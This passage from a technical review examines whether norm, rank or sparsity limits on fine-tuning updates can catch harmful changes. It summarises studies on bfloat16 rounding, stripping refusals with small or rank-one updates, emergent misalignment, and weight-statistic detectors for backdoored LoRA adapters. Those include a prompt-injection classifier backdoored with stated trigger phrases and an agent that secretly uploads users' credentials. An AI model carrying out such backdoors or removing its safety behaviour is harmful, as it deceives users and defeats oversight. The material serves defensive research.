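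The table applies this to a weight near 0.02 that starts exactly on a bfloat16 value. As in the earlier worked example, each step moves the weight by the learning rate. The last column gives the calculated share of such weights that would look unchanged after 1,000 steps with random signs.

| Learning rate | Steps needed if all agree in sign | Unchanged after 1,000 steps with random signs |
|---|---|---|
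| 0.000001 | 62 | 95% |
| 0.000003 | 21 | 48% |
| 0.00001 | 7 | 15% |

In this calculation, every weight in the master copy receives a thousand steps whatever the learning rate, but raising the rate tenfold turns an apparently sparse update into a dense one. The calculated shares cover much of the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in the published counts, and developers tend to use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable in its experiments.

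Rounding can make a merged LoRA update look partly sparse. In the earlier example of a rank-8 update with 0.9% of the base norm, a typical entry changes by 0.00018. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of the weights near 0.02 would round back to their old values after merging in bfloat16, and nearly all of them would if the update were ten times smaller.

### Evidence for the rounding explanation

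*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured weight changes during five kinds of reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each update changed more than 99.4% of the float32 weights but fewer than 1% of their bfloat16 copies.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* reports a similar pattern in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. This is strong evidence that missing gradients are not why most weights stay the same. An update has to be at least roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bfloat16 value immediately. At a learning rate of 0.000003, updates are typically large enough only for weights smaller than about 0.0008, and around 95% or more of the weights in each of the models examined were larger.

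The 99% figure describes a single step, so it doesn't contradict the lower shares found over whole training runs. Updates too small to change a bfloat16 value on their own can add up in the master copy until they cross a rounding boundary. After eight steps, more than 98% of the bfloat16 values were still unchanged.

If rounding produces the sparsity, larger steps or a more precise number format should remove it. *The Path Not Taken* raised the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The paper also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that sparsity mostly disappeared when they stored the weights in float32, although the model did no better at its task.

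A program that trains entirely in bfloat16, without an fp32 master copy of the weights, permanently loses small steps. With ordinary rounding and a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 might never move, because each step is far smaller than half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values and the next step starts from the old value. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports this problem in vision-language-action models, which control robots.

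Rounding also weakens the finding that sparse updates are nearly full-rank. A matrix filled with ones has rank one, but setting every entry above the diagonal to zero gives it full rank. Rounding the small entries of a low-rank update to zero can raise its rank in the same way. So the stored updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found to be nearly full-rank may have had lower rank before rounding.

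### What rounding may leave unexplained

*The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding amplifies sparsity but is not its only cause. In its account, reinforcement learning consistently makes larger changes in some parts of the network, and rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. Five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. When pairs of runs were compared in one block, the weights changed by both made up 55% to 60% of those changed by either, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

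Rotating the weights of two layers, without changing what the model computed, reduced the overlap in those layers to chance. The paper takes this as evidence that the structure of the pre-trained model determines where the changes appear. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and small weights are the easiest to move across a rounding boundary. Runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, so some overlap should appear even if training moves all weights equally. Comparing the float32 changes, or only weights of similar size, would better separate the two explanations.

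Mukherjee and colleagues think the more likely cause of sparse changes is instead that the training examples resemble what the model already produces. In one of their comparisons, supervised training on correct answers that the model itself had generated left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. Preference training on unfamiliar data, which they count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged. The type of training therefore does not determine on its own how sparse the change is.

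The proposed explanation for sparse updates is that familiar examples need little change to the weights. Under Adam, smaller gradients alone don't produce much smaller steps, so familiar data would have to make the steps cancel more often or lead developers to use lower learning rates. Some of the comparisons use released models whose settings could not be controlled. Data may well matter, but testing its effect would require matching the learning rate, the number of steps and the number format.

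### What a count of changed weights shows

The share of changed weights depends mostly on the training method, the learning rate and the number format. After a short run, a verifier could find that almost every weight has changed when comparing float32 copies of a model, but almost none when comparing bfloat16 copies. A limit on changed weights, and any proof that an update meets it, therefore has to specify the format.

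Sparsity alone does not show whether an update is benign or adversarial. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed more than 80% of the stored weights in every model that *The Path Not Taken* examined, so a benign update can be dense. Anyone fine-tuning a model can also make the update sparse by training only selected weights, lowering the learning rate or discarding changes afterwards, as DARE does. Some researchers link safety behaviour to sparse regions of the network, and if they are right, changing a small number of weights would be enough to do harm.

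If an attacker poisons the data but uses the same settings and number format as an honest user, the calculation for random signs predicts that both would change the same share of weights. As with the norm, any difference would have to come from how often the steps agree in sign.

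## How much harm fits inside a small, low-rank or sparse change

An attacker who copies an honest user's settings will usually meet any limit that honest users can meet, so the protection a limit offers depends on how much harm an update can do within it. Limits on rank and sparsity alone don't bound that harm, because neither restricts an update's size. A limit on the norm does bound it, but in a deep network the bound is too loose to be useful.

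### What a norm limit guarantees

The guarantee is the bound that Shang and colleagues use: an update of norm $\varepsilon$ moves the outputs by at most $L\varepsilon$. For a single matrix, $L$ is simply the length of the input, because

$$\|\Delta W x\| \le \|\Delta W\|_2\, \|x\| \le \|\Delta W\|_F\, \|x\| .$$

In a deep network, a change to an early layer passes through every later layer, and each can stretch it. The exact value of $L$ is hard to compute for a large network, so researchers usually calculate an upper bound by multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors.

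The 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from the earlier examples, with random entries of standard deviation 0.02, stretches a typical input by a factor of 1.28 and the worst-case input by about twice that, 2.56. Suppose 32 such matrices follow one another with nothing in between, and an update changes the first one's output by 1%. The final output would typically change by about 1% as well. The worst-case bound allows a change about 21 million times the final output's typical length, because the ratio of the bound to the typical change doubles at each of the 31 later matrices.

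Real networks normalise values between layers and add each layer's input to its output, so the figures would differ, but multiplying worst cases would still give a loose bound. The bound is loose because the worst-case directions of successive layers rarely line up. In this chain, guaranteeing a change of at most 1% would take a limit on the update about two billion times tighter than typical inputs require, and no benign update would meet it.

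A small difference in outputs can decide what a model does, so even an exact value of $L$ would not settle whether the model is safe. A language model gives each possible next token a score. Suppose the token that begins a refusal scores 5.0 and the one that begins a compliant answer scores 4.9. If the model always picks the highest score, lowering the first by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 makes it begin a compliant answer instead of a refusal. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A small shift at the start could therefore change the whole response.

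### The same norm in fewer directions

The effect of an update also depends on how it spreads its norm over directions. The figures below are calculated for the same random matrix, not taken from an experiment. The matrix has a norm of 82, and the update has 1% of that, or 0.82.

If the update acts equally in all 4,096 directions, it adds 0.0128 times the input's length to the output. Since the typical output is 1.28 times the input's length, this is a change of 1%. A rank-one update of the same norm is

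$$\Delta W = 0.82\, u v^{\top},$$

where $u$ and $v$ have length one. For an input along $v$, it adds 0.82 times the input's length, which is 64% of the typical output. With $r$ equally strong directions, the figure is 64% divided by $\sqrt r$.

| Rank of the update | Change on the most affected input, relative to the typical output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 64 | 8% |
| 4,096 | 1% |

For the same small norm, a low-rank update can therefore have a larger effect, but only on some inputs. A random input has about 1/64 of its length along $v$, so the rank-one update typically changes its output by about 1% too. Averaged over random inputs, the squared change is the same in every row of the table because it depends only on the Frobenius norm. A tester who tried inputs unrelated to $v$ would see little change. Both a backdoor and a benign correction to one narrow topic would fit this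 pattern.

Training can align $v$ with the inputs that matter. Each layer's gradient is built from its training inputs, so plain gradient descent concentrates the update on those inputs, whether the data is clean or poisoned.

A verifier could instead limit the spectral norm, which directly bounds the effect on the most affected input. Keeping every output change below 1% of the typical output would require a limit of 0.0128. The benign rank-8 LoRA update in the earlier merging example has singular values of about 0.26, roughly 20 times that limit.

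### Why a nearby model can behave differently

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, correcting a few of a model's answers always changes some of its other answers, however close the new weights are to the old ones. They call this unwanted change fine-tuning spillover.

A small weight change made for one input can change the output for another input just as much. For example, suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. To raise the output by 1 for the input (10, 0), gradient descent raises the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second alone. The output for (10, 5) also rises by 1, because its first number is also 10, while the output for (0, 10) stays the same.

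The general result concerns a model fine-tuned on a few examples with squared error and gradient descent. It assumes that the weights move little enough for the linearised account of fine-tuning to hold approximately. The derivatives of the outputs on the fine-tuning examples then span a small set of directions $S$ in which the weights can move. For some other population of inputs, Awasthi and colleagues define the tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ through

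$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v \in S,\ \|v\|=1} \mathbb{E}_x \|J_x v\|^2 .$$

$J_x$ holds the derivatives of the outputs for input $x$ with respect to the weights, so $J_x v$ is how fast those outputs change as the weights move along $v$. If $\gamma$ is large, every direction that fine-tuning can use also changes the outputs for the other population. The theorem states that

$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_x \|f(x;\hat\theta) - f(x;\theta_0)\|^2 \;\ge\; c \left( \frac{\gamma\, \|r_0\|}{\sigma} \right)^{2} .$$

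The left side is the spillover, where $\theta_0$ and $\hat\theta$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning. On the right, $r_0$ lists the gaps between the model's original outputs and the new targets, $\sigma$ is the fastest rate at which the outputs on the fine-tuning examples can change, and $c$ is a constant.

The proof has three main steps. First, the weights must move at least about $\|r_0\|/(2\sigma)$ to close the gaps, because the outputs on the fine-tuning examples change at a limited rate as the weights move. Second, nearly all of this movement stays within $S$, because the available directions hardly change over such a short distance. Third, each unit of movement within $S$ changes the other population's outputs by a root-mean-square average of at least $\gamma$. The rest of the proof shows that curvature is too weak to cancel this change.

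The bound $L\varepsilon$ limits how fast outputs can change as the weights move, and so caps the effect of a given movement. Here a similar limit implies that the weights must move by some minimum amount to learn the new answers. If the norm limit is set below that minimum, the fine-tuning fails, and if it is set above, the spillover still occurs.

The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, because $\gamma$ is a minimum over more directions. It also disappears if some direction in $S$ leaves the other population's outputs unchanged. For ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of examples, the theorem's lower bound on spillover may therefore be very small, even if the actual spillover is large.

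Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression, two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, each represented by 80 numbers. They drew inputs from two populations, A and B, each concentrated near its own six-dimensional subspace, and varied how many of the six directions the populations shared. After pre-training each model on 5,000 examples from both populations, they changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples and measured how much its outputs for B changed.

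With 32 fine-tuning examples and no shared directions, the average squared change for B was 0.0026 in the linear model and 0.0062 in the attention model. When the populations shared all six directions, it rose to 0.1555 and 0.1493. These are averages over 40 trials. In the attention model, penalizing distance from the pre-trained weights substantially reduced the movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

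In another experiment, B had the same centre as A but was more spread out, and spillover grew as B's inputs moved further from the fine-tuning examples. Part of this growth is expected, because doubling the length of an input to a linear model doubles the effect of any update. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning can affect inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

These models are tiny, and Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation still needs testing on real language models. Some spillover is harmless, and benign updates cause it too. But their results undermine the assumption that a model whose weights are close to its base model's must also behave similarly.

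### Losing refusals by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken a language model's safety training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed the same set-up in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and then gave it harmful requests. The model failed to refuse 53% of the requests after 10 examples, 91% after 50 and 94% after 100.

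These benign updates did serious damage. The percentages may overstate the danger, because the test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, including answers that would not help a criminal. A small number of examples also doesn't guarantee a small update, since a user can train on them many times at a high learning rate.

Models newer than Llama 2 (2023) can lose safety behaviour in a similar way. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became substantially less safe than the models they started from. Reasoning data is often carefully selected and unlikely to contain harmful material, so the loss of safety was again probably a side effect of training. However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that learning to reason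 typically takes longer training and larger weight changes than learning to follow instructions, so this result is better evidence that benign training can reduce safety than that a small update can.

### Where refusals sit in the weights

Wei and colleagues also asked how much of a model has to change before it stops refusing harmful requests. They scored each weight in two Llama 2 chat models by its importance for refusing these requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They then zeroed the weights that mattered for refusals but not much for ordinary instructions.

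In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing fewer than 3% of the weights made nearly every harmful request succeed. Average accuracy on six standard language tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing the weights most important for refusals without sparing those needed for ordinary tasks also destroyed safety, but accuracy fell to about 35%. The under-3% figure therefore depends on separating these two groups of weights, which overlap considerably.

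A similar analysis of directions gave an even smaller change. Wei and colleagues removed from each matrix the part that acted along six output directions important for refusals, after taking out any overlap with 96 directions important for ordinary tasks. Without any other manipulation, 71% of harmful requests then succeeded, and average accuracy was still 58%. The update to each matrix has rank at most six, so it would pass the rank-8 limit that Shang and colleagues used for GPT-2's attention matrices.

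Sparse and low-rank changes like these are not necessarily small in norm. Setting 3% of the weights to zero gives a relative norm of about $\sqrt{0.03} \approx 0.17$ if those weights are of typical size. Removing six of 4,096 directions gives about 0.04 if the matrix is equally strong in all of them, and more if the six are unusually strong. A tight norm limit might therefore catch a change that a rank or sparsity limit allows. But both figures are within the range that Wang measured for official instruction-tuned models, so a norm limit loose enough to allow all of those models would also allow both changes.

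If refusals depend on a small part of the model, one might try to protect them by forbidding changes there. Shang and Chen allow for policies that require certain layers to stay the same. Wei and colleagues tested a finer-grained version by freezing the weights most important for safety and fine-tuning the rest on Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
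|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped with 10 fine-tuning examples but made little difference with 50. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. An update can therefore break a behaviour without changing the weights whose removal would break it, so a policy that protects those weights could give false reassurance.

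Xue and Mirzasoleiman studied the opposite change, making unsafe models safer. They took three reasoning models that had become unsafe, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and trained them on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, its updates had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Rank-one LoRA, applied only to the feed-forward matrices, made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and mostly preserved their reasoning. Higher LoRA ranks did no better overall.

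The reverse of such an update also has rank one, so a rank-one change to each matrix can remove the refusals too. This example shows that the high rank of a full fine-tuning update may have little to do with the behaviour it was meant to change. Safety training may not be reversible at rank one in every model, since the method worked less well when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to a model trained for instruction following rather than reasoning.

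### Broad misalignment at rank one

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code, on examples that didn't mention the flaws, sometimes expressed hostile or dangerous views on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) then showed that a rank-one LoRA update could produce it.

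Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-one experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on answers that gave risky financial advice. They compared a single rank-one adapter with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. To measure misalignment, they asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model judge the answers. Misalignment rose sharply with both setups.

The rank-one adapter used $\alpha = 256$, while the rank-32 adapters used $\alpha = 64$. The usual scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, multiplies the product $BA$ by 256 in the first case and by 2 in the second. The experiment therefore shows that a rank-one update can be harmful, but not that it can be harmful under a tight norm limit.

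Rao and colleagues question how robust emergent misalignment is. In their first runs, about 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to make the model behave well again, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, so a model that gives bad advice unprompted may still refuse to help with a crime. How much harm appears to fit within a given rank thus depends on the training data and on which harm the experimenter measures.

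A broader change in behaviour may require changing even fewer parameters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in the internal activations of Qwen2.5 models that separates misaligned from aligned answers. They added one model's direction to the activations of another model that shared only its pre-training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, which has only a few thousand parameters. The rate is low, but the experiment suggests that a very sparse update could shift a model's behaviour on many topics.

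### Whether limits weaken an attack

Shang and Chen accept that small changes to the weights can have disproportionate effects, but they still expect limits on the update to weaken an attack by leaving the attacker fewer changes to choose from. One of their examples is a hypothetical fine-tuning service that has agreed to keep its changes to rank 4 but secretly adds a backdoor that needs rank 20. They do not measure how much less effective a backdoor becomes when it is limited to rank 4.

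Limiting the norm, rank or sparsity of an update shrinks the set of permitted updates. An unrestricted update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million free parameters, while an update of rank at most 8 has 65,472. But honest users face the same restriction, and a much smaller set can still contain many harmful updates. Halving a norm limit divides the volume of permitted updates to this matrix by 2 to the power of 16.8 million, yet an attacker could scale an update that the new limit forbids down to half its norm and, in the linear approximation, keep half its effect on the outputs.

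A limit on fine-tuning updates is most likely to help against attacks that require the model to learn a lot. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needed rank 256 to match full fine-tuning on programming questions, and an attacker teaching a model a comparably difficult skill might also need a high rank. Making a model stop refusing is different, because the model may already know how to answer. A rank limit could therefore keep honest users from teaching a model a useful skill while barely hindering this attack.

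In one direct comparison, low-rank fine-tuning produced more misaligned answers than full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code using each method, with the same starting weights and prompt format. On questions unrelated to code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after low-rank LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The model's internal activations moved towards the misaligned direction with rank-one LoRA (cosine similarity 0.17) and away from it with full fine-tuning (−0.10).

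Their explanation is that low-rank training can change the model in only a few directions, so adopting a generally harmful character may be an easier way to fit the examples than learning only to write insecure code. A model with enough freedom can learn to write insecure code and change little else. They also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the original weights, and concluded that the norm of the update did not account for the difference.

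The result is a counterexample to the idea that lowering the permitted rank must reduce the harm, but it doesn't show that high-rank updates are safer in general. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. The comparison on insecure code also used different learning rates for the two methods. The study covers one family of models, and some results come from a single training run.

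Their attempt to prevent misalignment from medical advice also backfired. When they steered the model away from the misaligned direction during full fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering with the same strength along random directions caused no such increase, and the result held in three separate training runs.

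## Norm and rank tested as detectors of adversarial updates

A harmful update can be small and low in rank, but adversarial updates might still tend to be larger or higher in rank than benign ones trained in the same way. Several researchers have tested this by training both kinds and comparing them. A simple norm statistic separated the two groups perfectly in some experiments and did little better than chance in others.

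### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to use the same learning rate, number of steps and LoRA scaling factor for benign and adversarial updates. The rank, the choice of trained matrices and the number format should match too.

Matching the amount of data is awkward because attackers usually add poisoned examples to a clean dataset. If both runs make the same number of passes through their data, the poisoned run takes more steps, but if both take the same number of steps, the poisoned run uses each clean example less often. Fixing the number of steps is better for a test of the norm, since extra steps alone can make an update larger.

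The random seed also affects the update, because it sets the starting values of LoRA's matrices and the order of the training examples. Two benign runs that differ only in their seed therefore produce different updates, so experimenters need several seeds, preferably the same ones for the benign and adversarial groups.

Even then, a poisoned dataset teaches the model something extra, such as giving a certain answer whenever a phrase appears. Learning something extra may increase the norm whether or not it is harmful. A stricter control would teach the benign model a harmless exception with the same number of examples. None of the studies below did this, although Vir and Bhatnagar came close by giving both groups the same amount of similar-looking data.

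A test also needs enough benign models to estimate how often the detector raises a false alarm. Suppose a verifier trains $n$ benign models and flags any update that scores above the highest of them. If a new benign update comes from the same distribution, its chance of scoring higher than all the others is

$$\frac{1}{n+1} .$$

With four benign models, that rate averages 20%, but it could be much higher for a particular set of four. The probability that it exceeds $f$ is $(1-f)^n$, so with four models there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 53%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the verifier would need 299 benign models.

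### A norm statistic that separated 34 adapters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) matched most of these settings. Lelle used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to recognise prompt injections, texts that try to override a language model's instructions. The clean dataset had 546 examples. To build the backdoor, Lelle added malicious prompts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and labelled them harmless, so that anyone who knew the phrase could get a malicious prompt past the classifier.

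With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the dataset, the backdoor worked on every malicious test prompt. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without the poison.

For the detection test, Lelle compared four benign LoRA adapters with 30 poisoned ones, which had between 15 and 24 poisoned examples each. All used rank 16, the same learning rate and 200 steps. For each of the 196 adapted matrices, Lelle divided the norm of the product $BA$ by the square root of the number of entries:

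$$n_i = \frac{\|B_i A_i\|_F}{\sqrt{d_i k_i}} .$$

This is the root-mean-square size of an entry, which makes matrices of different shapes comparable. The best detector was the standard deviation of these 196 values, which is high when fine-tuning changes some matrices much more than others. Every poisoned adapter scored above every benign one, giving an AUROC of 1. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

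However, the margin was small. The benign adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest benign score, a gap about a third as wide as the spread among the four benign adapters.

Lelle chose this statistic from 19 candidates after trying them on the same adapters, which can make a detector look better than it is. Even so, the result is unlikely to be luck. If the poison had no effect and the adapters were independent, a given statistic would have a 1 in 46,376 chance of ranking all 30 poisoned adapters above all four benign ones. This is good evidence that the poison changed the norms in this set-up, but four benign adapters are too few to set a reliable threshold.

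Poisoning raised the statistic by about 4.4% on average. A slightly longer benign run could have the same effect. If the norm grows in proportion to the number of steps, 209 steps instead of 200 would be enough, and if it grows with the square root, 218 would be. A verifier would have to know the length of the run quite precisely to tell poisoning from extra training.

The statistic also rose in adapters whose backdoor didn't work. Lelle trained one adapter each with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, and the trigger phrase succeeded no more often than it did without poison. All three scored above the highest-scoring benign adapter, and the one with 10 poisoned examples scored 1.113, higher than most adapters with a partly working backdoor. This could help a verifier find failed attacks. But it also suggests that the statistic rises when an adapter is trained to fit examples that contradict the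 rest of the data, in which case an honest dataset with a few wrong labels might raise it too.

Measures of rank were less useful. The entropy of the singular values reached an AUROC of 0.81 when averaged over all matrices and 0.92 for the feed-forward matrices alone. In both cases the poisoned adapters had lower entropy, and so lower entropy-based effective rank, which is the opposite of what Shang and Chen expect. Measures of how strongly a few singular directions dominate had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64.

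Lelle also found that the matrices whose norm grew most were not the ones the backdoor depended on most, although this comparison used only one pair of adapters. In the feed-forward layers, poison increased the norm most in the gate matrices, by 2.9%, and least in the down matrices, by 1.9%. Lelle then ran a poisoned model on prompts with the trigger, but replaced the outputs of some of its matrices with those from a benign model. In the group of four layers where this worked best, replacing the gate outputs cut the attack's success from 73% to 10%, while replacing the down outputs cut it to 3%.

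### The same statistic on other base models

Lelle repeated the experiment on a larger model from the same family and on a small model from another developer. The table gives the AUROC for the spread of the norms, which was the original statistic, and for the average of the norms.

| Base model | Benign adapters | Poisoned adapters | Spread of norms | Average norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
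| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

None of the features Lelle reported for the 7B model had an AUROC above 0.70. The best one detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters when Lelle set the threshold just high enough to avoid flagging any of the four benign ones.

On the 7B model, the seed affected scores more than the poison did. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (now in units of 0.00001) and those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had seen. A benign adapter with seed 42 could therefore score higher than a poisoned one with seed 1. The average effect of the poison was about a quarter of the standard deviation among benign adapters, compared with about four times the standard deviation on the 1.5B model.

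The larger model showed a weaker signal but learned the backdoor from fewer examples. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96% of the time on the 7B model and 31% of the time on the 1.5B model. The average score of those 7B adapters was 6.13, the same as the benign average.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the spread of the norms no longer separated poisoned from benign adapters, but the average norm did. The lowest average for a poisoned adapter was again only about 1% above the highest for a benign one. A verifier who had calibrated the detector on Qwen2.5-1.5B would not have known to switch from the spread to the average without first training poisoned Llama adapters.

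Lelle also built a behavioural test that puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and counts how many prompts get through. The threshold from the 1.5B model worked without adjustment on the adapters tested on both other models. The test's weakness is that its results depend on which phrases it includes. For a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the main score did not separate poisoned adapters from benign ones unless the test included that phrase or a close variant.

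### Thresholds at different ranks

Lelle also trained three benign and three poisoned adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32 on the 1.5B model. The table shows the results of applying the threshold from rank 16 to these adapters. Scores are again in units of 0.00001.

| Rank | Attack success, 25 poisoned examples | Benign scores | Poisoned scores | Benign flagged | Poisoned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
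| 8 | 53% | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 100% | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 100% | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At each rank, a threshold set for that rank would have separated the groups, but the rank-16 threshold flagged nothing at rank 8 and everything at rank 32. The rank-16 scores come from the original 34 adapters, and the attack success at that rank comes from a single adapter.

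A verifier can usually read the rank from the settings file that comes with an adapter, so this problem has a practical solution. Another problem is that the score is computed from $BA$ without the scaling factor $\alpha/r$. Lelle kept $\alpha$ at 16, so with the usual scaling the update is $2BA$ at rank 8 and $0.5BA$ at rank 32. The rank-8 adapters would then score about 15.5 to 17.1 and the rank-32 adapters about 6.3 to 6.7, and the same threshold would flag every rank-8 adapter and miss every rank-32 one. Two verifiers who both measure the norm could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same adapter if only one of them applies the scaling factor.

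The attack results give some support to the idea that limiting rank can weaken an attack. Lowering the rank from 16 to 8 roughly halved the backdoor's success rate, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%. An attacker might compensate by adding more poisoned examples, but Lelle did not test this at rank 8.

All of these results come from a single-author preprint that used one classification task and at most four benign adapters at a time. Lelle acknowledges that benign adapters trained for longer, or with other optimiser settings, could score above the current thresholds.

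### Earlier signatures in weights

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields and colleagues had already described a signature of backdoors, also called trojans, in image classifiers. The last layer of an image classifier has a separate set of weights for each class. In classifiers with a backdoor, the weights for the attacker's chosen class had a visibly different distribution from the rest. Checking for this signature requires neither test images nor the original model, but it worked on some models and failed on others.

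In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain and colleagues (2024) looked for the same signature in language models that classify computer code. They examined nine models with backdoors, trained either to find defects or to recognise duplicated code. They did not find the signature, even when they froze the pre-trained weights so that fewer weights could hold the backdoor. This is possibly because an image classifier with many classes has many normal sets of weights to compare against, while these code models had only two classes.

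### Comparing a suspect with a matched benign model

A verifier can avoid a fixed threshold by training a benign model the same way as the suspect model and comparing the two. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a backdoored software agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When its instructions gave a date in 2026, the agent carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. It did so on at least 99.6% of such requests and never mentioned the upload in its replies.

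Their benign model learned from the same conversations without the poisoned copies. For each weight matrix, they then compared the fine-tuned and base weights using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_w \left| F_{\text{tuned}}(w) - F_{\text{base}}(w) \right| .$$

$F(w)$ is the share of weights that are no larger than $w$, so $D$ is the largest gap between the two distributions. $D$ is not a norm, because if fine-tuning only swapped two weights, the update would have a positive norm but $D$ would be zero. The table gives the largest $D$ in each model, and the ratios compare it with the benign model's.

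| Base model | Benign, 200 steps | Poisoned, 398 steps | Poisoned, 199 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 (2.20 times) | 0.0058 (1.95 times) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 (1.46 times) | 0.0352 (1.25 times) |

The poisoned run was longer because its dataset was twice as large and both runs made two passes over their data. Comparing the models after the same number of steps removed almost half of the excess for the 8B model. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a model when the ratio exceeds 1.3, but the poisoned 8B model falls below that threshold when the number of steps is matched.

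Equal step counts may not make the training equal either. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over each run, it reaches zero by step 200 in the benign run but is only halfway down in the poisoned run. By the random-sign calculation, this alone would make the poisoned update's norm about 1.3 times larger. $D$ need not grow at the same rate as the norm, but a ratio of 1.25 is too small to rule out this explanation. The ratio of 1.95 on the 4B model is harder to explain this way.

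They trained only one benign model of each size, so they could not measure how much $D$ varies between seeds. The three poisoned versions at each size had nearly identical scores, but two of them were made by training the first one further. The benign 8B model's $D$ was more than four times that of the poisoned 4B model, so a verifier would need a separate reference for each base model.

The method requires the suspect model's training recipe, which the model's publisher could misstate. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how much the stated recipe can differ from the real one before the method fails. They also trained their benign reference model on the attacker's clean conversations. A website that hosts models would normally have to find or create similar data, which would add another difference between the reference and the suspect.

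Vir and Bhatnagar's sycophancy experiment on GPT-2 used more closely matched benign and adversarial data, since both were lists of numbers. They measured the Frobenius norm of the update to each part of the network and found nearly the same pattern in the poisoned and control models. Most of the change was in parameters shared across the network, and the individual layers changed little. Both sets of weights moved a distance of about 40 to 45 from their starting values.

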